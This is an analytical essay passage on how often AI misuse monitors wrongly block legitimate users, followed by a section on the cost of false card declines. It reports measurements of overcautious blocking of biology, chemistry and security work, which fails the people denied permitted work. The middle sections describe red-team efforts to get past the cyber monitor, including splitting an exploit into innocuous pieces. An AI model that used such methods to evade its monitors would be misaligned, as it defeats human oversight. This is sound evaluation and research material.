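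Anthropic's earlier monitors blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, the new model predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it outperformed models built specifically for protein work. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. It said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even with overly broad safeguards. It also said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

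Despite that average, the monitor blocked nearly everything in one field. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. The monitor must therefore have blocked at least 38% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

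Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred access for foreign nationals, and because Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The miss therefore added almost no harm. Anthropic classed the behaviour as a borderline case from the safety margin that involved only routine defensive work.

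Anthropic nevertheless trained a stricter classifier aimed at this behaviour. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure measures recall on only one technique, which did little harm. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, measured part of that burden. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning model scored 54.8% on a software engineering test, roughly 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8, which answers Fable 5's blocked requests, scored 45.3%, so Fable 5 had lost about half of its lead. Scores for professional-services tasks barely changed.

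The cost rule doesn't justify this change if it counts only the harm a miss does to the public. It might if it also counts the harm to Anthropic, which had lost its newest product for almost three weeks. A company in that position has a strong reason to block whatever alarms a regulator, even where weaker models would do the same work, and the users it blocks bear much of the burden.

### Fewer blocks, from August to November

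The August rewrite of the biology rules was the first large reduction. It let Fable 5 answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and help health professionals with more clinical work. Anthropic kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% fall in biology fallbacks is a relative figure. R&D World pointed out in September that Anthropic had not published an absolute false-positive rate or described the make-up of the test set. An 85% cut would leave 13.5% of elementary biology questions blocked if the old monitor stopped 90% of them, and 3% if it stopped 20%. Anthropic also published no recall figure for the rewrite.

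Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with changes to the cybersecurity rules. Users could now ask it to find flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but the monitor still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that attackers more often have to use. Anthropic chose a wider margin because the new model was better at cyber tasks. Anthropic still expected far fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, though more than with Opus 5.

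Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives and attributes part of it to the decision to allow searches for flaws. The rest presumably came from a better classifier. In a separate test, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's monitor blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's.

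A wider margin also affects work that has nothing to do with security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), highlights a footnote in Anthropic's results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic published much more evidence about recall for this release than for the August rewrite. Fable 5.1's monitor got the maximum score on a collection of harmful cyber requests. That rules out a large loss of recall on familiar kinds of abuse, but a perfect score can't show whether the monitor is getting worse on harder cases. Even a monitor that caught 1,000 out of 1,000 harmful requests could have a true miss rate of 0.3%.

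Tests where someone tries to get past the monitor are more informative. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model, see which ones the monitor blocked, and go back to try something else. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

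These results support the claim that the monitor stayed resistant to deliberate attacks while blocking defensive work less often. They cover only cybersecurity, and the testers worked for or with Anthropic.

Fable 5.2 came out on November 9. In Anthropic's early testing in its chat and coding products, blocks fell by about 55% compared with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If those two fields accounted for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

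Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust. As in August, the drop in blocks alone can't confirm this, and the figure covers both correct and mistaken blocks.

### Is the margin justified?

Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that missing misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In June, an anonymous biologist objected in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind this claim. The biologist also doubted that a multiple-choice virology exam measures danger, and argued that whoever wants to restrict a technology has to prove that it is unusually harmful.

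One reply is that the expected harm can be large even when the evidence is weak. A 1% chance that a model gives attackers serious help could outweigh the burden on legitimate users if the resulting harm is large enough. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. But a company could use this reasoning to block almost anything by imagining a bad enough outcome, so the biologist's demand for tests that others can examine is fair.

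Public test results are mixed. In an exercise for Mythos 5.2 involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet graders have never given a report from these exercises more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model was below the company's higher danger level for biology, but he was not convinced that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If it wouldn't, a company can't safely narrow its margin just because the last test looked reassuring.

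The argument also requires that Fable give attackers something they can't get elsewhere. The Amazon episode is the best evidence against this, because Anthropic itself showed that much weaker models could do the same tasks. In biology, however, Anthropic concluded from its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else. Both findings can be true, which is a reason to set the margin separately for each subject and even for each kind of task.

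Any such advantage is temporary. The biologist expected Chinese models to catch up with the frontier in less than a year. As they catch up, each miss adds less harm, so the margin should shrink. But every company could then cite its competitors' models as a reason to relax. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum standards to prevent such a race.

The harm from a wrong block may not be small compared with the harm from a miss. Axios reported in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the export controls. They feared the restrictions would weaken American cyber defences, since defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said that no fix would leave the model as useful to defenders. The biologist made a similar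 point about medicine, where better models could speed up the search for new therapies.

The company can account for this in the cost rule by adding it to the cost of a false positive. In the break-in example, a miss cost $4,000 and a wrong block $1. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 wrongly blocked security requests would have led someone to fix a flaw that later causes $100,000 of damage. That raises the average cost of a wrong block by $10, to $11. The ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a wrong block falls from 4,000 to about 360, and the threshold rises from 0.025% to about 0.27%, roughly eleven times as high.

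The defender loses less if the fallback model can find the same flaw, or if the defender can get trusted access. Anthropic has two programmes that give verified organisations looser safeguards, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic had recently expanded both when it released Fable 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The life sciences programme was still invitation-only in September, so most biologists had no way round the block for the first few months.

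A margin is also justified only if it catches abuse that a narrower monitor would miss. It should catch harmful requests that an attacker has made look slightly more innocent, but it helps much less when the attacker breaks the work into pieces that are harmless on their own. In ten sessions of Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1, testers gave the model pieces that the rules allowed, without saying what they were for. Four of these sessions ended in a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. A margin wide enough to stop such pieces would also block a great deal of ordinary programming.

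Finally, Anthropic says the alternative to a broad monitor was to wait for a more precise biology classifier, which it estimates would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The August rewrite came 59 days after launch, which fits that estimate. Compared with a delay, the broad block made almost nobody worse off, because programmers and lawyers got a better model two months sooner and biologists kept the older one they would have had anyway.

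One objection is that Anthropic chose the launch date. It could have started on the classifier earlier or had a verification programme ready for biologists at launch. The comparison with a delay also gets weaker over time, because a better classifier would have been ready after a few months anyway. Nor does the comparison apply to July's stricter cyber classifier. That classifier was needed to bring the model back, but it left programmers with a worse version of a product they had already been using.

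## How often AI monitors stop legitimate users, and which users

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, while an earlier Anthropic monitor flagged 0.05% of queries. A session can contain hundreds of queries and counts if even one is flagged, so these rates don't mean Fable 5 blocked people a hundred times as often. Published rates differ in what they count, and an average over all traffic doesn't show which users are blocked.

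### What a published rate counts

The best-documented figures come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. In the 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a version aimed only at chemical weapons on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points compared with the same model without classifiers. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase is measured per conversation and excludes conversations the model would have refused anyway.

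The refusal rate depended heavily on the rules and thresholds. An earlier prototype, which also covered biological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because the researchers had prioritized robustness. An improved version with the same broad scope refused about 1.74%. For the chemical version, the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while staying within several limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations, and another was 5 percentage points on a collection of harmless requests that look suspicious.

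The second generation's 0.05% comes from the silent run, or shadow deployment, that Cunningham and colleagues conducted on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The researchers had set the thresholds of several earlier designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset. On production traffic those designs refused between 0.036% and 0.073%, so the rate on WildChat was higher than the live rate by less than a factor of three.

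Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the original 0.38% and reports an 87% drop. However, one rate is per query and the other per conversation, and the rules differed too. A better comparison is with the paper's 0.073% rate for the older design on production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one, but the researchers preferred the final design because it needed less compute and was harder to break.

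The same post describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. A flag rate includes correct flags. For base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

flag rate = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*

If a monitor flags 0.05% of queries and 1 query in 100,000 is abusive, correct flags make up at most 0.001% of traffic, so nearly all the flags must be mistakes. If 1 in 4,000 is abusive and the monitor catches 90% of abusive queries, the false-positive rate is only about 0.028%. When abuse is this rare, the flag rate is in practice an upper limit on the false-positive rate. A more precise estimate requires someone to label the flagged queries.

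A monitor can also have a low false-positive rate because it is meant to block a broad range of requests. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its false-positive rates were lowest for three classifiers, including one for biology. But when the biology classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's request, the block doesn't count as an error, because the request, like the penetration tester's, is of a kind meant to be blocked.

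### From exchanges to people

If a monitor flags 0.05% of legitimate exchanges, a user with 2,000 exchanges has a 63% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.9995^2,000 ≈ 0.63). Someone who sends 40 messages each working day reaches 2,000 exchanges in ten weeks. In an organisation with 50 such users, at least one flag is almost certain.

This calculation assumes that every exchange has the same independent chance of a flag. If instead 1% of users have a 5% chance on every exchange and everyone else has none, the average is still 0.05%. But after 2,000 exchanges, 99% of users have never seen a flag, and the rest have had about 100 each. For any given average, unequal chances mean that fewer users are flagged at least once, but those users get more flags on average.

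Reports from users look much more like the unequal case. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, even when the message was "Hello" (The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*). The greeting is very unlikely to have been the cause. Fable's monitor also reads files and stored memory, so something left over from earlier work may have triggered it.

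In a similar case, a developer reported on the forum of Cursor, a code editor, that every action in an internal software project produced a policy error with Claude Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.6 had worked on the same project for weeks (thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*). If flags were independent and each had a 0.05% chance, the chance of three in a row would be one in eight billion, so something about the project must have triggered them.

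### Complaints from security staff and programmers

Most of the public complaints come from people whose work resembles an attack. According to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use*, users filed over 30 reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in April 2026. The reports described blocks on cybersecurity teaching material, computational structural biology and ordinary programming. Some users already had an exemption for security work, but it didn't apply when they connected through the API. In a Cursor thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable*, someone replying for Cursor blamed Anthropic's stricter filters and said they produced many false positives on legitimate code.

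With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI began sending suspicious traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cyber Safety* that this could affect security professionals and developers whose legitimate work looks suspicious. It expected the change to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure.

A share of traffic is a particularly poor guide here because OpenAI was applying these checks to whole accounts. One mistake can move all of an account owner's work to the weaker model, including work unrelated to security. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

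A personal blog post, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, lists at least ten complaints about Codex made between April and July 2026. They came from people doing system administration, government software work and defensive security, among others. One user reported that false positives also blocked the verification process meant to fix them.

These complaints show which kinds of work monitors stop, but not how often. Thirty reports could mean that thirty users were affected or thirty thousand. Programmers are also more likely than nurses or teachers to file a public bug report, so they would seem to be stopped more often even if everyone had the same false-positive rate.

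Some restrictions are designed to apply to a single profession. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5's limits on frontier AI development would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. If the people doing that work sent 1 in every 1,000 requests, and all the affected requests were theirs, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests.

### Block rates by subject

Sharma and colleagues measured this concentration directly by running their chemical-weapons classifiers on several kinds of harmless chemistry question.

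| Test material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry queries from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

The first and third rows count only blocks beyond the model's own refusals. A chemist who asked questions like those in GPQA would be blocked at nearly 70 times the average rate. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers didn't understand advanced chemistry well enough to tell it from weapons work. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, which supports that explanation.

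An outside test of Fable 5 found even sharper differences between subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which names no author, put the first 15 MMLU questions in each of eight subjects to Fable 5 through Claude Code. Fable 5's monitor blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same set-up.

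The test's overall false-positive rate of 36% mostly reflects its choice of subjects, and adding more mathematics questions would have lowered it. With only fifteen questions per subject, a gap like the one between high-school biology and virology would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the gap between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance, and it fits Anthropic's later statement that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

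Professional evaluators ran into the same pattern. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index fell back to Opus 4.8, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. By contrast, none of the 15 computer security questions in the unsigned test triggered a block, probably because MMLU asks about concepts, while the monitor targets practical work such as writing exploits.

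### The same task with a different protein

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a prompt's subject on refusals from the effect of its danger. They work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had encountered refusals in their own research. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one about a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models. Another 15 prompts made plainly harmful requests, with no medical or defensive purpose.

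The table shows refusal rates for some of the models.

| Model | Harmless human protein | Toxin or most controlled organism | Plainly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
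| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Nearly all of the Claude refusals came with the same safety-policy reason, which suggests that a separate filter blocked the requests rather than the model judging each one. The Claude figures are therefore probably closer to measuring a misuse monitor than the figures in most refusal studies.

Refusal rates also varied widely within the field. Across the four Claude models tested, refusals on human proteins ranged from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 84% for designing an enzyme and 100% for making a protein more stable, though only three of the 47 tasks involved stability. Two biochemists in the same laboratory could therefore be refused at very different rates. In an automated pipeline, a refusal at one step can end the whole run. At a refusal rate of 1% per step, a 100-step run would finish only 37% of the time.

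Opus 4.7 refused prompts about harmless proteins more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. Weidener and colleagues found no gain in detection, since both models refused every toxin prompt. Opus 4.7 may be better at detecting disguised harmful requests, but the test included none, so it couldn't have shown this.

The researchers rank models by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, counting a refused toxin prompt as correct and a refused human-protein prompt as a mistake. Grok 4.20 leads with 79 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets only 13. But the toxin prompts have a legitimate research purpose, and a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin could be the start of an antidote. If only the plainly harmful requests count as abuse, Gemini's score rises to 92 and Grok's to 97. Opus 4.7 gets 23 either way.

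### Why studies of the same model disagree

Other tests give quite different numbers. In *SciHazard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 74.8% of harmless science queries but only 54.5% of harmful ones. In RefusalBench, the same model refused 32.3% of the harmless prompts and all of the toxin prompts. Neither test estimates how often the model refuses an average scientist, because the researchers chose prompts that would be hard to judge.

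*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared refusals of 1,000 safe queries from real users with refusals of 200 safe prompts that researchers had written to contain alarming words. Across the defences tested, unnecessary refusals were consistently more common on the artificial prompts. Prompts like these are useful for finding a monitor's weak points, but they are far less common in live traffic.

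Refusals can also distort other error rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 biological sequences for defensive purposes, half of them stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 37 of the 100 harmless sequences and 57 of the 100 toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The study's recall and false-positive rates exclude refused sequences, so for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 they cover about half the set. A model could therefore score very well on both rates while refusing too many sequences to be useful for screening.

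### Language

There is much less evidence on how false positives vary by language than on how they vary by subject. SC Media's summary mentions Claude refusing to process Russian prompts, but a few complaints aren't enough to tell whether Russian speakers have a higher false-positive rate than English speakers.

A monitor's instructions can cause it to stop some groups of legitimate users more often than others. The 2025 constitutional input classifier had to flag any conversation that was completely unintelligible, and any that tried to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever its content. Attackers use invented codes, but a linguist documenting a rare language has an innocent reason to teach it to a model. And if the classifier reads a language poorly, it may flag harmless messages in that language as unintelligible.

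*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models that answer harmful prompts because the prompts are in languages with little training data. A correction made three models refuse more of these prompts, but also some harmless ones they had previously answered. The newly refused harmless prompts lay closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless than those the models still answered. The study concerns the models' own refusals, but a company that lowers a monitor's threshold for one language should expect the same trade-off for speakers of that language.

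### One threshold for everyone, or equal false-positive rates?

If legitimate security staff get many more false flags than other users, a company could raise the threshold for security work until the two groups' false-positive rates match. The monitor might then miss more abuse, as the invented service with 100 million exchanges a day illustrates. Suppose 1 million of those exchanges concern security, including half of the 1,000 abusive ones. The recall and false-positive rates below are also assumptions.

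| Policy | False flags on security work | False flags on other work | Abuse caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 50,000 (5%) | 49,500 (0.05%) | 900 (450 + 450) |
| Equal false-positive rates | 1,000 (0.1%) | 99,000 (0.1%) | 660 (200 + 460) |

A single threshold and separate thresholds that equalize false-positive rates both produce about 100,000 false flags a day, but the separate thresholds miss 240 more abusive exchanges. They remove 49,000 false flags from security work but let 250 more abusive exchanges through, or one for every 196 flags removed. The extra 49,500 flags on other work catch only ten more. If the scores are calibrated in both groups, a single threshold catches at least as much abuse as any pair of separate thresholds with the same total number of false flags.

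Equal false-positive rates would also be unfair, because users doing other work would lose answers on much weaker evidence than users doing security work. About 17% of flags on security work would be correct, compared with fewer than 0.5% of flags on other work. With one threshold, about 0.9% of flags are correct in both groups. When base rates differ, a monitor can't have the same recall, false-positive rate and precision in both groups unless it makes no mistakes.

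A single threshold minimises cost only if a wrong block costs the same in both groups. In the earlier example of the unfixed software flaw, blocking a defender cost $11 on average, compared with $1 for an ordinary user. At $11 each, removing the 49,000 false flags on security work would save $539,000. That would justify missing 250 more abusive exchanges if each miss cost less than about $2,160. The company could make this change without adding false flags elsewhere.

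A single threshold is also unfair if the same score corresponds to a different chance of abuse in different groups. Suppose a request that scores just high enough to be blocked has a 1% chance of being abuse if it's in English, but only a 0.1% chance if it's in Russian. The company is then blocking Russian speakers on much weaker grounds. It should check for this by comparing how often flags just above the threshold are correct in each language. A difference in false-positive rates alone doesn't prove miscalibration, because one group may ask more legitimate questions that resemble abuse. Correcting the scores would bring the company closer to its intended threshold in both languages, and need not reduce the total abuse caught.

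A looser threshold for security staff only works if attackers can't easily get it by claiming to be defenders. Verification makes false claims harder and should lower the base rate of abuse among approved users, so a suspicious request from one of them is less likely to be abuse than the same request from an unverified user. The same rule for weighing missed abuse against wrongful blocks would therefore block fewer of their requests.

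Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, gives approved security professionals three tiers of access with fewer classifier blocks. Classifiers may interrupt unapproved users during work such as malware analysis, although Anthropic had listed malware reverse engineering among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers weren't meant to stop. Anthropic warns that even approved users may still be blocked when doing permitted work.

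Verification leaves the burden on legitimate users who can't get approval. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier and need a paid plan. For organisations, Anthropic considers their legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A student, or a defender at a company whose country's legal environment counts against it, may therefore face the stricter threshold while doing the same harmless work as an approved user.

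## What false declines cost in lost customers

The threshold rule requires a cost for each false positive, which includes the business a company loses when it wrongly stops a customer. Most of the evidence comes from false declines, in which a bank or shop refuses a genuine card payment on suspicion of fraud. The customer may try the card again, pay with another one, or give up on the purchase. Some customers complain, use the card or the shop less afterwards, or leave for good.

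The loss from a false decline can fall on the bank or the shop. If the bank declines the payment and the customer pays with another bank's card, the shop keeps the sale but the first bank loses its fee. If the shop's own software declines the payment and the customer buys elsewhere with the same card, the shop loses the sale but the bank still earns its fee. It is often unclear whether an estimate of "the cost of false declines" covers the bank's losses, the shop's, or both.

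### Estimates of declined value

*Overcoming False Positives* (2015), by the US research firm Javelin, estimated that $118 billion of genuine payments were declined in the United States in 2014, compared with $9 billion lost to card fraud. This widely repeated estimate combines an online survey of 3,200 consumers in November 2014 with census data and Javelin's own sales forecasts. Riskified, which sells fraud screening to online shops, sponsored the paper, though Javelin says it worked independently.

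The two figures aren't comparable. The $9 billion is money lost, while the $118 billion is the full price of everything people tried to buy, including purchases they then completed with another card.

The larger figure also fits poorly with the survey behind it. Javelin put the number of affected cardholders at 33 million, so the figure averages about $3,560 each. But about 60% of declined cardholders said their declined payments totaled less than $250 for the whole year. The other 40% would need to have averaged at least $8,500.

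Javelin also attributed more than 90% of the declined value to physical shops. Online false declines came to about $8.8 billion, roughly the same as Javelin's figure for online fraud the year before.

Other estimates vary enormously. The payments company Ethoca put declined online purchases worldwide at $145.9 billion a year, according to The Paypers' *Ethoca explains false declines to enable merchants increase card acceptance* (2016). That is 1.9 billion purchases averaging $77, whereas Javelin's 127 million average $926. *Authentication Dead-ends*, from the Visa-owned company Verifi, gives $8.6 billion in false declines. A 2020 press release on Business Wire quotes a projection of $443 billion by 2021. These figures cover different places, years and kinds of payment, so they can't all measure the same thing. The record of a declined payment doesn't show whether the person paying was the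 real cardholder, so better payment statistics wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

### What customers say they did

In Javelin's survey, 32% of declined cardholders said they had stopped buying from the shop, 26% said they bought less, and 42% reported no change. About 480 respondents had experienced a decline, so the 32% has a margin of error of around four percentage points. Among those born in 1980 or later, 42% said they had stopped buying there. Javelin also reported that 39% of declined cardholders had abandoned the card.

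PNC's *Payment optimization in the digital era* cites a finding that 41% of consumers say they will never shop with a brand again after a false decline.

None of these surveys has a comparison group of similar customers who had no decline. People often stop using shops and cards for other reasons, so nobody can tell how many of the 32% would have left anyway. Respondents also had to remember the decline and guess its cause, and a decline for insufficient funds can look much like one for suspected fraud to the customer.

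### What account records show

Published studies that compare wrongly declined customers with a matched group are very hard to find. The most direct data come from Fiserv, which provides technology to card issuers. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* reports that Fiserv found the number of active cards fell by 20% and monthly spending by 15% after two or more false declines. CUInsight's *Fiserv and Mastercard help financial institutions approve more genuine transactions* adds that both figures cover the six months after the last decline.

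These customers were heavier spenders to begin with. Cards with two or more false declines averaged $2,100 in spending a month, compared with about $850 for cards with none. An expensive holiday could both trigger the declines and make spending in the following months look low by comparison. Some cards also fall out of use in any six-month period. Even so, Fiserv's figure of 20% after at least two declines is only about half of the 39% who told Javelin they had abandoned their card.

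Studies of fraud victims have better comparison groups. *Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty* (Somanchi and Telang, 2016) used five years of records from a large US bank. It matched each of 20,104 customers who had reported an unauthorised payment with about three similar customers who hadn't. Within six months, 6.7% of the victims had closed all their accounts, compared with 3.8% of the others. After adjustment for age, balance and other characteristics, the difference was 3.2 percentage points. A second test compared recent victims with customers whose fraud was further in the past, and put the effect at only 1 percentage point. The bank had refunded the money in all these cases.

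The closest group to wrongly declined customers may be the 1,962 whose fraud claims the bank rejected, since they too had told the truth as they saw it and the bank had disagreed. Of them, 13.1% left, an adjusted increase of 7.3 points, or 2.7 points in the second test. The researchers hadn't yet built a matched group for these customers. They had also lost money, which a false decline doesn't usually involve, so a single false decline probably drives away fewer people.

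The same two researchers later studied the records of 422,953 bank customers with Vamsi Kanuri. Roddel (2025), in *Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty, retain more defrauded customers*, reports that victims were 40% more likely to leave than other customers if the bank couldn't say who was responsible. Applied to the 3.8% base rate from the earlier study, that is an increase of about 1.5 percentage points, within the earlier range. When the bank did identify the culprit, victims were 62% less likely to leave than customers who had never been defrauded. That result is surprising, and it conflicts with the 2016 figures, in which 5.7% of customers left after the bank had traced the payment to a merchant, compared with 3.8% in the comparison group.

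Customers who stay may change their behaviour only briefly. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) examines a data breach at an Indian food delivery platform. Digital payments fell by about 9% relative to cash, then recovered within three months, and very few customers left.

A company can measure the effect on its own customers with an experiment. In late 2022, the food delivery company Deliveroo tested its rules for requiring extra proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode, by exempting one group of users from each rule and keeping the rule for another. According to Deliveroo's *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023), many of the rules cost more in lost orders than they saved in fraud, and the company cut its identity checks by nearly 40% without increasing the risk of fraud. Deliveroo didn't publish how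 many customers the checks had driven away, but it could have found out by following both groups for six months.

The same method works for outright blocks. The Paypers' *Why understanding your fraud false positive rate is key* recommends letting through a random sample of payments that the system would normally refuse. A card company can afford the few extra frauds this would let through. An AI company could do the same with suspected spam, but not with requests that might help someone make a weapon.

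### Adding attrition to the cost of a false positive

Attrition, the loss of customers, enters the cost of a false positive as one of three terms:

C_FP = *L* × *m* + *h* + Δ*q* × *V*

*L* is the chance that the sale is lost, *m* is the profit on it, and *h* is the average cost of handling complaints and calls. Δ*q* is how much the false positive raises the customer's chance of leaving, and *V* is the profit the company could still have expected from that customer.

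The formula uses the increase in customers leaving, which is easy to confuse with the total who leave. In the 2016 bank data, 6.7% of fraud victims left, but about 3.8% would probably have left anyway, so using 6.7% would more than double the apparent loss. *V* should be the value of the customers who get stopped. In Fiserv's records, these were the heaviest spenders, so the value of an average customer would be too low.

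In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues used a similar formula to score fraud analysts at a large online shop. They assumed that a wrongly declined customer had a 50% chance of abandoning the order and a 10% chance of leaving for good, and that future purchases were worth three times the current order. A false decline therefore cost 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order value. They set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the order value, so the threshold for declining an order is 0.8/3.8, or a 21% chance of fraud.

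Only one of these inputs came mainly from data. Customers returned an average of 2.3 times in a year, which the researchers extended to a longer period. They couldn't tell from the records how many people completed the purchase another way, so they assumed half did. The 10% came from conversations with the analysts, who said the shop was confident of keeping its customers. When the researchers tried other plausible values, the threshold ranged from 5% to 62%.

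Suppose a bank is deciding whether to decline a €100 payment. If it loses its 1.75% fee on half of wrongly declined purchases, as Wedge and colleagues assumed, a wrong decline costs it about €0.88 in expected fees. If one customer in five phones to complain and each call costs €5, complaints add €1 on average. The customer brings in €60 of profit a year and would otherwise stay for five more years, so *V* is €300. A missed fraud costs the bank €100.

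| Assumed increase in the chance of leaving | Attrition cost | Total cost of a false decline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €1.88 | 1.8% |
| 1 point (lower estimate from the 2016 bank data) | €3.00 | €4.88 | 4.6% |
| 3.2 points (higher estimate) | €9.60 | €11.48 | 10.3% |
| 39 points (Javelin's survey, taken at face value) | €117.00 | €118.88 | 54.3% |

If the bank used the survey figure, it would approve payments that were more likely than not to be fraudulent. The two record-based estimates also favor different methods, because one is below and the other above the roughly €7 at which the cheaper method changed in the BBVA test.

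Missed fraud also drives customers away, so the rule should count attrition from both missed fraud and false declines. If a missed fraud also raises the chance that the customer leaves by 3.2 points, the threshold for the €100 payment drops only from 10.3% to 9.5%. For a €10 payment it drops from 52% to 35%, because the added risk of losing the customer costs the bank almost as much as the fraud itself.

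### Do blocked users leave AI services?

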